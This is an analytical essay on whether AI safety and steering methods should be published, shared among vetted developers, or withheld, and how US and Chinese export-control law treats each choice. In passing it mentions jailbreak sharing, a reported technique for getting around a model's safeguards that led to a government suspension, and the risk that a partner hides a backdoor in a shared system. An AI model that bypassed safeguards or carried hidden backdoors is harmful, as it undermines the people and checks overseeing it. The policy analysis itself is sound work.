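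Estimating $T_b$ from the largest companies is another error, because they may reinvent a method within months or hire someone who knows it, whereas a university or a start-up may wait years. Suppose publishing would benefit large companies by 2 a month for 3 months and let censors do harm worth 3 a month for 4 months. Counting only these two groups, publishing has a net value of −6. If small developers would also gain 1 a month for 18 months, the net value is +12.

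Commey describes a case where even an established company lacked the tools it needed. In July 2026, an AI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts open models. Commercial models refused to analyse the attack for the company because the evidence contained real attack commands. It finished the analysis with GLM-5.2, a Chinese model it could run itself. The case concerns access to models, but small developers can be just as dependent on what others choose to release.

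One paper's effect is also easy to overestimate when similar work is already public. For a new policy-driven classifier, for example, $h$ should include only the harm from its improvements over public classifiers. A censor that can already block most criticism of its leader gains little from a classifier that blocks slightly more.

Shevlane and Dafoe would object to taking this reasoning too far. They advise researchers to set aside the arguments that a paper is only incremental or that someone else will publish anyway, and to ask what rule the whole field should follow. Suppose 20 papers each cut the error rate of a censor's classifier by 5%. Each author would be right to say that their own paper made little difference, but together the papers would cut the error rate by 64%.

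The right approach depends on what the decision can still affect. Nobody can take back methods that are already public, so an author acting alone should count only what the new paper adds. A rule that many laboratories follow can also keep the next 20 papers from being published, which makes $T_h$ longer than any single author would estimate. It also lengthens $T_b$, especially for small developers, so anyone proposing such a rule has to estimate both delays for all the work it would cover.

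## Partial release and sharing among vetted developers

A researcher who doesn't want to publish a method in full can still release part of it. The researcher can publish the results without the recipe, publish later, or publish with passages removed. Other options are to show the complete work to approved people or to give it to other developers under an agreement. These choices differ in what outsiders can check and in what leaks:

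| Form of release | What an outsider can still check | What leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Results without the recipe | How the finished model behaves, if anyone can use it | That the method works, and roughly how well |
| Delayed release | Everything, once the delay ends | Nothing from the paper until then, though staff may talk |
| Redaction | The conclusions and the remaining evidence | The conclusions, and hints about what is missing |
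| Access for approved researchers | Only what those researchers report | Whatever they or their computers let out |
| Exchange among developers | Almost nothing, unless members report on it | The full method, to every member and anyone who breaks into one |

Publishing only the results is often a poor compromise for a steering method. A ministry can learn from them that the method is possible and worth paying someone to rebuild, as OpenAI's competitors did with its reasoning model o1. But the results alone don't let a safety team use the method, or tell whether the gain came from the method or from better data. Publishing only the results works better when they are the useful part, for example when a researcher shows that a popular safeguard fails but keeps the successful attack private.

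Delayed release can be better than both publishing now and never publishing. In the previous section's break-even example, publication let censors do 3 units of harm a month for 12 months and gave safety teams 2 units of benefit a month for 18 months. Waiting 12 months would prevent all 36 units of harm and lose only 24 units of benefit. After that, censors would have the method anyway, so further delay would hurt only the safety teams. But nobody knows when censors would get the method, and announcing the paper in advance could help them get it sooner.

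### What METR could tell the public about Anthropic

The nonprofit METR, which evaluates advanced AI models, has recently worked under both redaction and approved access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that a METR team had started to receive employee-like access to the company. Anthropic argued that it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Instead, evaluators would examine the information and give the public evidence and reasoned conclusions.

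METR investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Under the terms described in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact any information that was not already public. METR could disclose that there were redactions and say whether a finding depended significantly on the redacted information.

METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and noted that some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what they covered.

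METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR's main analysis of benchmark scores gave a 1.9-fold speedup, and that other assumptions about task difficulty gave speedups from 1.1 to 2.9. Readers can examine this analysis but not the internal evidence that might narrow the range. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that Anthropic also redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, which bears on whether the acceleration will continue. METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

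Even so, the public learned something it could not have found out alone. Anthropic's public risk report from August said that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version put the central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but METR thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

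Anthropic also withheld the redacted material from elected politicians. In late November, Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, asked the company to explain the redactions. Its head of UK and Ireland replied on 4 December. The reply, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), declined to give the committee the full report or the missing information, and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

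METR had done an earlier review under terms that look worse, because Anthropic could veto its publication altogether, according to Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic redacted nothing, but the reviewers had seen only an internal risk report, whereas the later team saw training metrics and scores for unreleased models. A report without redactions may therefore just mean that the evaluators saw little worth hiding.

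Redaction seems to suit evidence about risk better than it suits methods. A legislator can act on METR's conclusion without seeing all the data behind it, but a safety team can't do much with a training method whose key steps are missing. Redacting a methods paper works only if the dangerous part, such as examples of harmful answers about weapons, is separate from the useful part.

METR's right to disclose redactions is worth copying, because readers of a report with marked gaps at least know that something is missing.

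### Leaks from approved recipients

Every recipient of a confidential method gives attackers another place to steal it from. In August 2026, METR (2026) described two security incidents from earlier in the year. In March, attackers stole a key to public AI models and used it to spend a substantial amount of credit. In May, attackers systematically probed METR's public systems and tried, but failed, to reach internal data through a connection METR had left exposed by mistake. METR believes nobody obtained sensitive information, and it increased its spending on security.

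The risk of a leak grows with the number of recipients. Suppose, for illustration, that each recipient independently has a 2% chance of leaking a method in a given year. The chance of at least one leak that year is about 11% with six recipients and about 45% with 30. A scheme that includes many small research groups is fairer but less likely to keep the method from censors.

### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

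The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body launched in July 2023, runs the best-known information exchange among developers. In March 2025, its *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* reported that all its member companies had signed a voluntary agreement. The Forum's May 2026 policy brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, names the participants as Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

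Anything they share under the agreement must relate to one of three categories. The last column of this table is a judgement about censorship, which the agreement does not address:

| Category | Examples | Possible use to a censor |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities and exploitable flaws | Jailbreaks, hostile inputs, poisoned training data | Blocking the tricks that users rely on to get suppressed answers |
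| Threats | People who might attack or manipulate a model, and signs of an attack | Little, unless the censor treats its critics as attackers |
| Capabilities of concern | Ability to help with biological or nuclear weapons, hack computers or act autonomously | Very little |

The Forum kept the scope narrow to focus on serious risks to national security and public safety. It also limits what recipients may do with the information. The brief lists nine permitted uses, including testing models, improving safeguards, responding to incidents and doing safety research. Several are allowed only for safety or security purposes. The Forum also set up legal and technical arrangements for confidential exchange, which it says protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law.

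The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, a progress update from February 2026, says that members had shared material ranging from jailbreak repositories to "enhanced safety protocols". The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test datasets for dual-use prompts, which could have an innocent or a harmful purpose. The update says the sharing supported members' efforts to make their models safer. But it doesn't say how much they shared or describe any improvement in detail, so outsiders can't verify that claim.

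### Whether the agreement covers safety methods

The agreement says members share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, but it does not list safety methods. It mentions safety research only as something members may do with that information. The phrase "enhanced safety protocols" suggests that they also share some defensive techniques, though the Forum doesn't define it. A fix for a particular jailbreak would probably qualify, but a better way to make a model follow any written constitution probably wouldn't, because it doesn't concern a specific weakness or threat.

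Commercial and legal pressures also discourage companies from sharing such a method. A company that can steer its models more precisely has a better product, and may not want to help its competitors catch up. Antitrust law makes close cooperation between competitors risky, since regulators may suspect them of colluding. Neither the February update nor the May brief explains what the Forum's antitrust limits are, but the brief warns that uncertainty about what companies may legally share can undermine the arrangement, and it calls for clearer protections.

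Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, doubts that private exchange can replace publication. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) writes that detailed private sharing between competitors is very hard, socially and legally, and has proved so when people have tried to organise it. Companies mostly learn about each other's safety work from publications, which Cotra finds often lack the practical detail another company would need to reproduce the work. If Cotra is right, withholding a method from the public would also withhold it from most of the developers that a vetted scheme is supposed to reach.

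### Plans to extend sharing

The Forum wants to bring in more participants, starting with a pilot for other leading AI companies. It is also exploring ways to share information with governments. The February update mentions plans to distribute tools that would benefit the wider safety community but are too sensitive to release publicly. These tools could include safety methods, which would extend the Forum's sharing beyond its three categories.

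Three of the Forum's members are working on a separate organisation. Digital Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that the idea came from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who modelled it on the self-regulatory body that oversees American brokers. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the companies plan to create it without government oversight and hope to launch it by early 2027. A standards body would not necessarily share methods, but it could give the same few companies more influence over what counts as a safety purpose, a term on which the Forum's limits on use depend.

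No Chinese company is among the Forum's six participants, and the Forum has not said whether the planned pilot could include one. Chinese companies take part in some open projects. In October 2026, the Agentic AI Foundation (2026), which develops open standards for AI agents, announced that China's Ant Group had joined. But Chinese and American developers appear to have no confidential channel for exchanging safety methods. Chinese developers now get American safety methods mainly from publications, so sharing methods only among vetted developers would cut them off from work on shutdown and correction that they also need.

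### What rivals could safely share

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, examined whether countries such as the United States and China could work together on safety research. They identified four risks of doing so:

1. The work could advance dangerous AI capabilities everywhere.
2. It could advance a rival's capabilities more than one's own.
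3. It could expose sensitive information about other strategic technology.
4. It could give a partner the opportunity to do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor in a shared system.

Bucknall and colleagues then assessed four areas of research and concluded that verification and protocols pose fewer difficulties than infrastructure and evaluations. Verification means checking claims about an AI system, such as how much computing power its developer used to train it. Protocols are agreed procedures, such as standards for reporting incidents. Infrastructure covers shared software and computers, and evaluations are tests of what a model can do.

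The table gives their reasons for three of the areas:

| Risk | Verification | Protocols | Infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advances capabilities everywhere | Unlikely if it only confirms known facts | Unlikely, because protocols record existing knowledge | Possible, because general tools have many uses |
| Helps the rival more | Possible if it reveals something new about a model | Minimal | Possible, but other users of a shared system might notice |
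| Exposes secrets | Possible if inspectors visit a data centre | Avoidable by leaving out sensitive subjects | Possible if it builds on national systems |
| Lets a partner do harm | A backdoor could fake compliance | No direct way, though states may bend standards in their favour | A partner could misuse computing power or add a backdoor |

Evaluations raise similar concerns. Testing whether a model can help someone build a nuclear weapon, for example, may require secret information about such weapons. Even so, Bucknall and colleagues don't advise against cooperating on evaluations or infrastructure. They also suggest developing verification tools in the open and rewarding anyone who finds a backdoor, so publicity makes these tools safer.

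Their four risks don't include a partner government using a safety method against its own citizens. Adding this risk would strengthen the case for verification. A tool that confirms whether a developer trained a model on a particular dataset doesn't help anyone control what the model says, and it could help outsiders expose covert censorship. Adding the risk would also make protocols look less harmless, because a shared procedure for testing refusals can just as easily test whether a model refuses forbidden political questions.

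### The precedent of permissive action links

Sharing safety technology with a rival has a Cold War precedent. In the early 1960s, Bucknall and colleagues write, the United States shared with the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised detonation of nuclear weapons. Both countries could see the benefit of preventing an accidental escalation, and the early devices were simple enough for American experts to explain without giving away sensitive information about the weapons.

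The link also gave Soviet leaders firmer control over their own arsenal. The United States presumably accepted this because an unauthorised detonation could have started a war that destroyed both countries. Research on shutting down and correcting AI systems involves a similar trade-off, since it strengthens whoever controls a system but also protects everyone else from a system that nobody controls.

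The comparison with permissive action links doesn't extend to general steering methods. A permissive action link only prevents unauthorized use of a nuclear weapon, while a general method for steering models could also be used for censorship. Many AI safety methods, such as RLHF, are also harder than a permissive action link to explain separately from the technology they protect.

Any such sharing would have to build on fairly limited contacts. Bucknall and colleagues found that American researchers co-author AI safety papers with Chinese researchers more often than with those of any other foreign country, although most American safety papers have no foreign author. Official cooperation has been much rarer. The two governments held a dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November their leaders agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Sharing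 a method privately with a foreign partner can also trigger export controls that usually don't apply to open publication.

### What safety institutes could share

Government safety institutes could also exchange methods. In *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, Thurnherr (2025) proposes rules for what the British and American AI Safety Institutes (AISIs), as both were then called, should share with an international network of similar bodies.

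Thurnherr asks two questions about any information that seems useful to share. Could it include a company's proprietary information? Could it advance AI capabilities or endanger national security if it leaked? If the answer to both is no, the institutes should share it. If the answer to either is yes, they should keep it from the network for now, though they might give it to a trusted ally. Anything less clear needs a decision case by case. Applied to particular kinds of information, the rules give these results:

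| Tier | Examples |
|---|---|
| "No brainers", to share by default | Standards for testing and risk management, testing software, definitions of an AI incident |
| "Gray area", to decide case by case | Early safety research, detailed testing methods, forecasts of AI capabilities, test results after a model's release |
| "High trust", to withhold by default | Model weights, secret algorithms, access to unreleased models, test results before release |

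Test results can become easier to share after a delay. Sharing them before a model's release could help a competitor and damage the institute's relationship with the developer. After release, they move down to a less restricted tier. Thurnherr worries about the relationship because a developer that no longer trusts an institute may stop giving it information, and the institute may have no legal power to demand it.

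A new steering method would probably fall into the grey area if it came from a university, and into the high-trust tier if a company owned it. Neither placement takes censorship into account, so an institute worried about censorship would also have to ask whether a government in the network could use the method to control what its citizens read. Thurnherr's standards and incident definitions would mostly pass this test, but a detailed method for measuring how well models follow rules might not.

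### Small safety groups and powerful members

Vetted sharing keeps steering methods from small safety groups but leaves them with large companies, which run the most widely used chatbots and could themselves become censors.

The concern about small groups is well founded. The Forum shares only among its members, all six of which are large developers. Anthropic chooses which evaluators get deep access. Cotra says scientists outside the companies already struggle to take part in debates about safety standards because they know so much less. These scientists also have different incentives, since they would suffer from a loss of control over AI but gain much less than company staff from faster progress.

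In the previous section's example, publishing the method brought a benefit of 6 to large companies and 18 to small developers, and did harm worth 12 through censorship, for a net value of +12. Sharing the method only with the large companies would keep the benefit of 6 and, if nothing leaked and no member became a censor, avoid all of the harm. The net value would be +6, which is better than withholding the method from everyone but worse than publishing it. Vetted sharing would be the best choice only if the harm it prevented were greater than the 18 that small developers would lose.

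The concern about powerful members is partly right. Large companies would often get a steering method soon anyway, so vetted sharing may add little to what they can already do, but this also means the scheme benefits the members who need it least.

The Forum's rules on permitted use offer some protection, but its public accounts don't explain how it would detect a violation or what would happen to the violator. Much also depends on who defines safety. China's national standard treats incitement against the state as a safety risk, so a company that wanted to sell its chatbot there could describe political refusals as a safeguard. Publication at least lets outsiders study a method and build tests for its misuse, whereas they wouldn't know to look for a method that only members knew about.

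The objection is much weaker for information that only developers can act on. If someone discovers a new jailbreak, the companies whose models are vulnerable need the details to fix the problem, and a small safety group can usually wait until they have fixed it. Auditors can likewise share their private test questions with one another. The Forum's existing categories mostly contain information of this kind, so its success with jailbreaks is little evidence of how well the same arrangement would work for training methods.

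Hosting could help with some tools. If the Forum or an institute ran a safeguard classifier on its own computers, a small group could send it text and receive verdicts without getting a copy of the classifier. The host could refuse a customer who submitted a list of banned political views. Hosting would work less well for a training method, because the small group would have to hand over its model and data and could not study or improve the method.

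## Export-control law on publishing research

US export-control law mostly exempts open research, but it can apply when researchers choose to keep their work confidential. A group that shares a steering method only with approved recipients, to protect people from censorship, may therefore have to check the nationality of everyone who sees it.

The main rules are the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces. They cover software and technology as well as goods. "Technology" here means information for developing, producing or using something, so a description of a training method can qualify as technology.

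### What counts as an export

BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* defines an export as sending an item out of the United States "in any manner", which includes emailing code to a colleague in London. Releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country is also an export, called a deemed export. It counts as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency.

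Under *15 C.F.R. § 734.15*, someone can release controlled technology without handing over a copy, either by letting a foreign person inspect something that reveals it or by explaining it to them in conversation. A professor in California who shows controlled source code to a visiting student from China has exported it to China. BIS's *Deemed Exports* explains that the rule doesn't apply to US citizens, permanent residents or people with protected status, such as refugees.

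Deemed exports include source code, which programmers write and read, but not object code, the compiled form that a computer runs. Model weights do not fit neatly into either category. Like object code, they are long strings of numbers that only a machine can use directly, but they also hold the results of training.

Many exports don't need a licence. Whether one does depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and how they will use it. If an item isn't on the Commerce Control List, the exporter usually needs a licence only for embargoed countries, restricted organisations or prohibited uses. Separate sanctions laws can also limit how authors and conferences deal with a recipient.

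### Published information and fundamental research

The EAR has two exclusions that protect most academic work. Under eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, unclassified technology or software is outside the EAR once it is available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Posting it on a public website or presenting it at an open conference is enough. But if a file's owner approves each download or forbids recipients to share it, the file probably isn't published in this sense, even if hundreds of people have it.

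Under the same regulation, authors can send an unpublished manuscript to foreign co-authors, editors, reviewers and conference organisers if they intend the work to become public once accepted. Sending the same manuscript to the same people would not be protected if the authors meant to keep the work confidential.

Export controls still apply to two kinds of published file: some encryption software, and code that a machine tool can use directly to make a gun. The government added these exceptions by regulation and could try to add one for AI.

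The other exclusion, for fundamental research, applies before anything is public. BIS's *"Technology" or "software" that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* defines this as research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share widely, as long as the team hasn't agreed to limit their release to protect proprietary information or national security. Technology and software from this research are outside the EAR if the researchers intend to publish them. A student from any country can therefore attend the laboratory meeting where researchers first show that the method works. According to BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs*, the exclusion applies whether or not a journal accepts the paper.

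This exclusion covers the results of research but not confidential material used in it. If an AI company gives a university its secret training recipe, the recipe remains subject to export controls, even though the university's own findings may not be. Guidance from the University of Hawaii calls such material "input data" and the results "output data".

The exclusions lead to different treatment for the four things a researcher might share:

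| | Open to everyone | Kept confidential |
|---|---|---|
| Paper describing a method | Outside the EAR | Subject to the EAR, and showing it to a foreign student can be a deemed export |
| Source code | Outside the EAR, apart from the two exceptions | The same as for a confidential paper |
| Model weights | Probably outside the EAR, if anyone can download them and pass them on | Sending them abroad is probably an export, but the status of access inside the country is unclear |
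| Hosted access to a model | Traditionally not an export, because the user never receives the model | The same, though the government took a different view in June 2026 |

### How withholding brings a method under control

The fundamental research exclusion depends on researchers' intentions, so they can lose it. Under a note in the regulation, once a researcher, institution or company decides to keep results "restricted or proprietary", those results become subject to the EAR if they fall within its general scope.

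A researcher's motive probably doesn't matter, because the note about withheld results isn't limited to proprietary and national security restrictions. The definition of fundamental research mentions only those two kinds, so a researcher worried about censorship could argue that a human-rights restriction is neither, but it would be risky to rely on this argument.

Agreements with other people can have the same effect. The regulation lets a sponsor check that a paper doesn't accidentally reveal the sponsor's proprietary information, and it allows a temporary delay to protect a patent. It makes no such allowance for a private safety board that can stop a paper because a censor might use it. A group that gave a funder this power would no longer be free to publish. However, research that goes through voluntary US government review still qualifies if the researchers release it in line with that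 review.

The exclusion applies again once all the restrictions expire or the parties remove them. If researchers agree to a binding 12-month embargo, their method would be subject to the EAR for those 12 months. If they choose to wait but still intend to publish, they can probably keep the exclusion, though the regulation doesn't specify how long they can wait. When authors redact a paper, the exclusion covers only the public part.

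Some precautions are counterproductive. The export-control office at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory tells its staff that they can use the fundamental research exclusion only if they have accepted no limits on the research team's citizenship. A professor who agreed with a sponsor to keep Chinese students off a project would lose the exclusion that allowed those students to take part.

A researcher can work through the rules in this order:

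1. Check whether the material is already public. If it is, and neither exception applies, the EAR does not restrict it.
2. If it isn't public, check whether it comes from fundamental research, whether the team intends to publish it and whether anyone else can prevent publication.
3. If the exclusion doesn't apply, look for the item on the Commerce Control List.
4. List everyone who will have access, with their location and, if they are in the United States, their citizenship and residency status.
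5. Check those people, their organisations and the intended use against the licensing rules.
6. If the rules require a licence, get it before sharing anything. If they don't, keep a record of the reasoning.

The control list does not appear to have a general entry for alignment methods, so a university that withheld one from publication would usually need no licence to share it with most recipients. Its new duties would mainly be checking and record-keeping. But the withheld method would also remain subject to any new restriction, which the government can impose very quickly.

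### When encryption was a munition

The US government has tried before to control the spread of a technique that researchers wanted to publish. Until late 1996, it classified strong encryption software as a munition, and anyone exporting it needed a State Department licence.

Export controls on encryption software did not stop people from exporting the same code in print. In 1994, the US State Department allowed the export of Bruce Schneier's book *Applied Cryptography*, which included pages of source code, but not of a floppy disk holding the same code. Supporters of the encryption program PGP later exported its source code as printed books, which volunteers in Europe scanned back into computers. *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control frameworks* (Sherman, 2026) argues that controls on digital goods have historically worked far less well than controls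 on physical ones. Encryption is a good example, and a training method that fits in a paper would be at least as hard to contain.

Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle and a paper explaining it. The State Department first treated both as munitions, then conceded that the paper was not one. Bernstein sued in 1995. A federal district court ruled that source code is speech and that the licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint, meaning a government restriction on speech before it is published. While the case was pending, the government moved commercial encryption to the Commerce Department's list, and the court found that the new rules were also an unconstitutional prior restraint.

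In May 1999, a panel of the federal Ninth Circuit appeals court agreed by two votes to one. The majority held that encryption source code, as cryptographers use it, is expressive. It found the rules to be an invalid prior restraint because they gave officials almost unlimited discretion, set no firm deadline for a final decision and did not provide for proper review by a court. The judges emphasised that they were not holding that all software is expressive, or deciding the status of object code.

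That opinion is no longer law because the Ninth Circuit withdrew it in September 1999, when it decided to rehear the case with a larger panel. The government relaxed its rules in January 2000, before the rehearing, and the appeals court sent the case back to the district court, which dismissed it in 2003. No appellate judgment in *Bernstein* survives, though people still cite the case as having established that code is speech.

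*Junger v. Daley* concerned Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio who wanted to post encryption programs online for a course on computers and the law. The Commerce Department told him that a printed textbook chapter containing code needed no export licence, but that an electronic copy might. The district court sided with the government because it considered source code mainly functional. In April 2000, the appeals court for the Sixth Circuit reversed, holding that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It added that courts should consider what code can do when they weigh the government's reasons for regulating it. The judges returned the case to the lower court without deciding whether the export rules were constitutional, because the rules had changed.

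People can now publish encryption source code with few formalities. Regulators relaxed the rules under pressure from lawsuits and an industry that was losing sales, not because of a final court ruling.

Code that runs a training method is similar to the code in *Junger*. A paper about the method has stronger protection, since even the State Department eventually stopped restricting Bernstein's paper. Model weights have a weaker claim to protection, because nobody explains an idea to a colleague by writing out billions of numbers. Interpretability researchers do study weights to learn how a model works, though, so experts can get some information from them. Neither case decided how the First Amendment would apply to weights.

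### From model weights to hosted models

In January 2025, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences to export the weights of closed models trained with at least $10^{26}$ computing operations. The rule excluded weights that were already public. A university's fine-tuned version of a small open model would have been far below the threshold.

The newsletter AI Central reports that the Trump administration rescinded the rule that May, while Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes a policy of not enforcing it. The Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and told officials not to enforce it in the meantime, so both accounts have a basis. Exporters still have reason to check the current text, because a government can drop a non-enforcement policy more easily than it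 can write a new rule.

On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department went further by controlling access to models that stay on their developer's computers. It sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, a notice that a particular company needs a licence for particular items. The letter covered Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, and applied to foreign persons everywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States.

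In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic reported that the letter arrived at 5:21 pm and gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that someone had shown the government a way around Fable's safeguards. It had reviewed a demonstration of the technique, which found a few minor, already known software flaws, and said other public models could find them too. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it turned off both models for everyone.

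On 26 June, the government let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to certain trusted partners, including their foreign employees, and exempted Anthropic's foreign staff from the order. On 30 June, it lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored access the next day. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* reports that the company had agreed to security commitments.

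Lawyers at Mayer Brown raised several objections to the letter:

- It seemed to treat a model itself as controlled technology, whereas the 2025 rule had covered only weights. It did not identify any controlled item that someone would need the model to develop, produce or use.
- It treated access over the internet as a release of technology. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had taken the view that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that BIS doesn't already have it.
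- It relied partly on a rule about military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia, but demanded a licence for every foreigner everywhere.

Mayer Brown also thought the models' reported hacking abilities gave the government a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services. That supports some restriction but doesn't explain why Anthropic would need a licence to serve a hospital in Canada.

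A customer took similar objections to court. *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the plaintiff was a US company with developers in Canada. The government lifted the controls within a week of that report, which left much less for a court to decide. The law firm HSF Kramer suggests that companies may get faster results by cooperating with regulators than by suing them, but if every company cooperates, the legal question will remain unresolved.

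The June letter concerned products, not research papers, but it was based on the military-intelligence rule, which lets BIS require a licence for any item subject to the EAR. That includes confidential methods but not published research.

### A university group with an unpublished method

Suppose a professor and three doctoral students at a US university find a way to make a chatbot follow a long rulebook more reliably. One student is American, one is an Indian citizen with US permanent residence, and one is a Chinese citizen on a student visa. They have a draft paper, the training code and the weights of an open model they fine-tuned. No sponsor can stop them from publishing.

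As long as the professor and students intend to publish everything, the fundamental research exclusion covers the paper and the code. It should also cover the weights if they count as technology or software. All three students can work on the project, and the professor can send the draft to a co-author in Berlin.

The group then decides that the method would help censors too much. It will publish the test results, keep the training procedure secret, and share the code and weights with three developers, one of them in London. From the day of that decision:

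| Material | What changes |
|---|---|
| Test results | Nothing, because the group still intends to publish them |
| Training procedure and code | They become subject to the EAR, and new releases to the Chinese student are deemed exports to China |
| Fine-tuned weights | Sending them to London is probably an export, and access in the laboratory is uncertain |

The student with permanent residence can continue as before. The Chinese student already knows the procedure, but each new version of the code would be another release. If the Chinese student took the code home to Shanghai on a laptop, that would be an ordinary export to China.

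The university's export-control office would next try to classify the material. If it isn't on the control list and no recipient or use is restricted, the group could probably let the student keep working and send the files to the developer in London without a licence. But if the group received a letter like Anthropic's, it would have to stop both until it got a licence.

The group could instead run the model on its own server and let the London developer send it prompts. Under the older BIS opinions, this would probably not be an export, because no code or technology would leave the university.

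Posting all three items publicly would end most of these duties at once. This is a weak reason to publish, because the paperwork for a method that isn't on the control list matters little compared with the good or harm the method might do. The group should speak to the export-control office before it decides to withhold anything or signs an agreement with a developer, since either step can change the status of work already under way.

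### Whether the government could stop a safety paper

Authors who decide for themselves to withhold a paper raise no First Amendment problem, because the amendment restrains the government and not private people. BIS would raise one if it removed the exclusions for some safety research and required a licence to publish it.

Researchers who challenged such a rule would have a strong case. In the 1971 Pentagon Papers case, the Supreme Court let newspapers publish a secret history of the Vietnam War because the government had not overcome the heavy presumption against prior restraints. The Court has also required licensing systems for speech to provide quick decisions and prompt judicial review, the safeguards that the *Bernstein* panel found missing. The export-control law of 2018 still exempts most licensing decisions from ordinary judicial review. The Justice Department itself concluded in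 a 1978 opinion that the munitions rules were unconstitutional insofar as they required private scientists to get permission before disclosing their ideas about cryptography.

A licensing rule for ordinary safety papers would also seem inconsistent with official policy on federally funded research. UIDP's *Contract Accord 7*, a guide to research contracts between universities and companies, quotes a directive under which "the mechanism for control" of federally funded fundamental research is classification. The policy makes an exception for restrictions in existing statutes, and it doesn't bind Congress.

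The government could cite precedents too. In 1979, a federal judge temporarily barred the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after others published similar information, so no higher court reviewed the order. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on giving training and expert advice to listed terrorist groups, even for peaceful purposes, but stressed that people could still speak independently of those groups. The government could also use *Junger* to argue that a detailed training recipe is closer to a tool than to an idea.

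*Holder* would help the government much more in stopping a researcher from directly advising a foreign censorship office than in stopping a paper addressed to the public. The *Progressive* order is the best precedent for suppressing a paper, but it concerned thermonuclear weapons, whereas a steering method does no damage until someone trains a model with it and uses that model against people.

A court would probably strike down a general licensing rule for safety papers. It would be more likely to uphold a narrow order against publishing instructions for a biological weapon, which might appear among the examples used to train a safeguard classifier. Rulings on code and weights are much harder to predict, and the government might prefer to restrict those and not the paper. Such an order would achieve little if the method is easy to rebuild from the paper's description.

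### China's draft controls

China is revising its export rules for AI and, like the United States, treats public knowledge more leniently. On 16 October 2026, the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies to their catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (Announcement No. 48, 2026) lists 23 of them under AI, covering large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. Under the announcement, the controls will exclude technology already in the public domain through open-source release, academic papers or similar routes.

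The public could comment until 15 November. No final catalogue appears to have followed by early December, so the proposed bans and licensing requirements are still a draft. But a temporary measure already requires anyone exporting a listed technology to first register the recipient, destination, intended use and expected value. It covers transfers of ownership and licensing for use abroad, including deals that were unfinished when the announcement came out.

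*商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (谢 and 黄, 2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua, gives the Chinese commerce ministry's explanation of its draft revision to the catalogue of technologies whose export is prohibited or restricted. The draft would prohibit exports of technology that uses AI to generate and mutate malicious code, and restrict exports of technology that helps find software vulnerabilities. Releasing a controlled AI technology as open source would count as an export but would qualify for automatic licensing, with approval granted more or less on filing. Joint research using resources abroad would be treated the same way.

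The Chinese draft is slightly stricter than US law about new work, because its exclusion, as written, covers only what is already public, while the US exclusion applies once researchers intend to publish. The explanation mentions automatic licences for open-source releases but not for new academic papers, so it is unclear whether an author would have to file anything before publishing one. The ministry's examples concern hacking, and a method for making chatbots follow rules may not be on the list.

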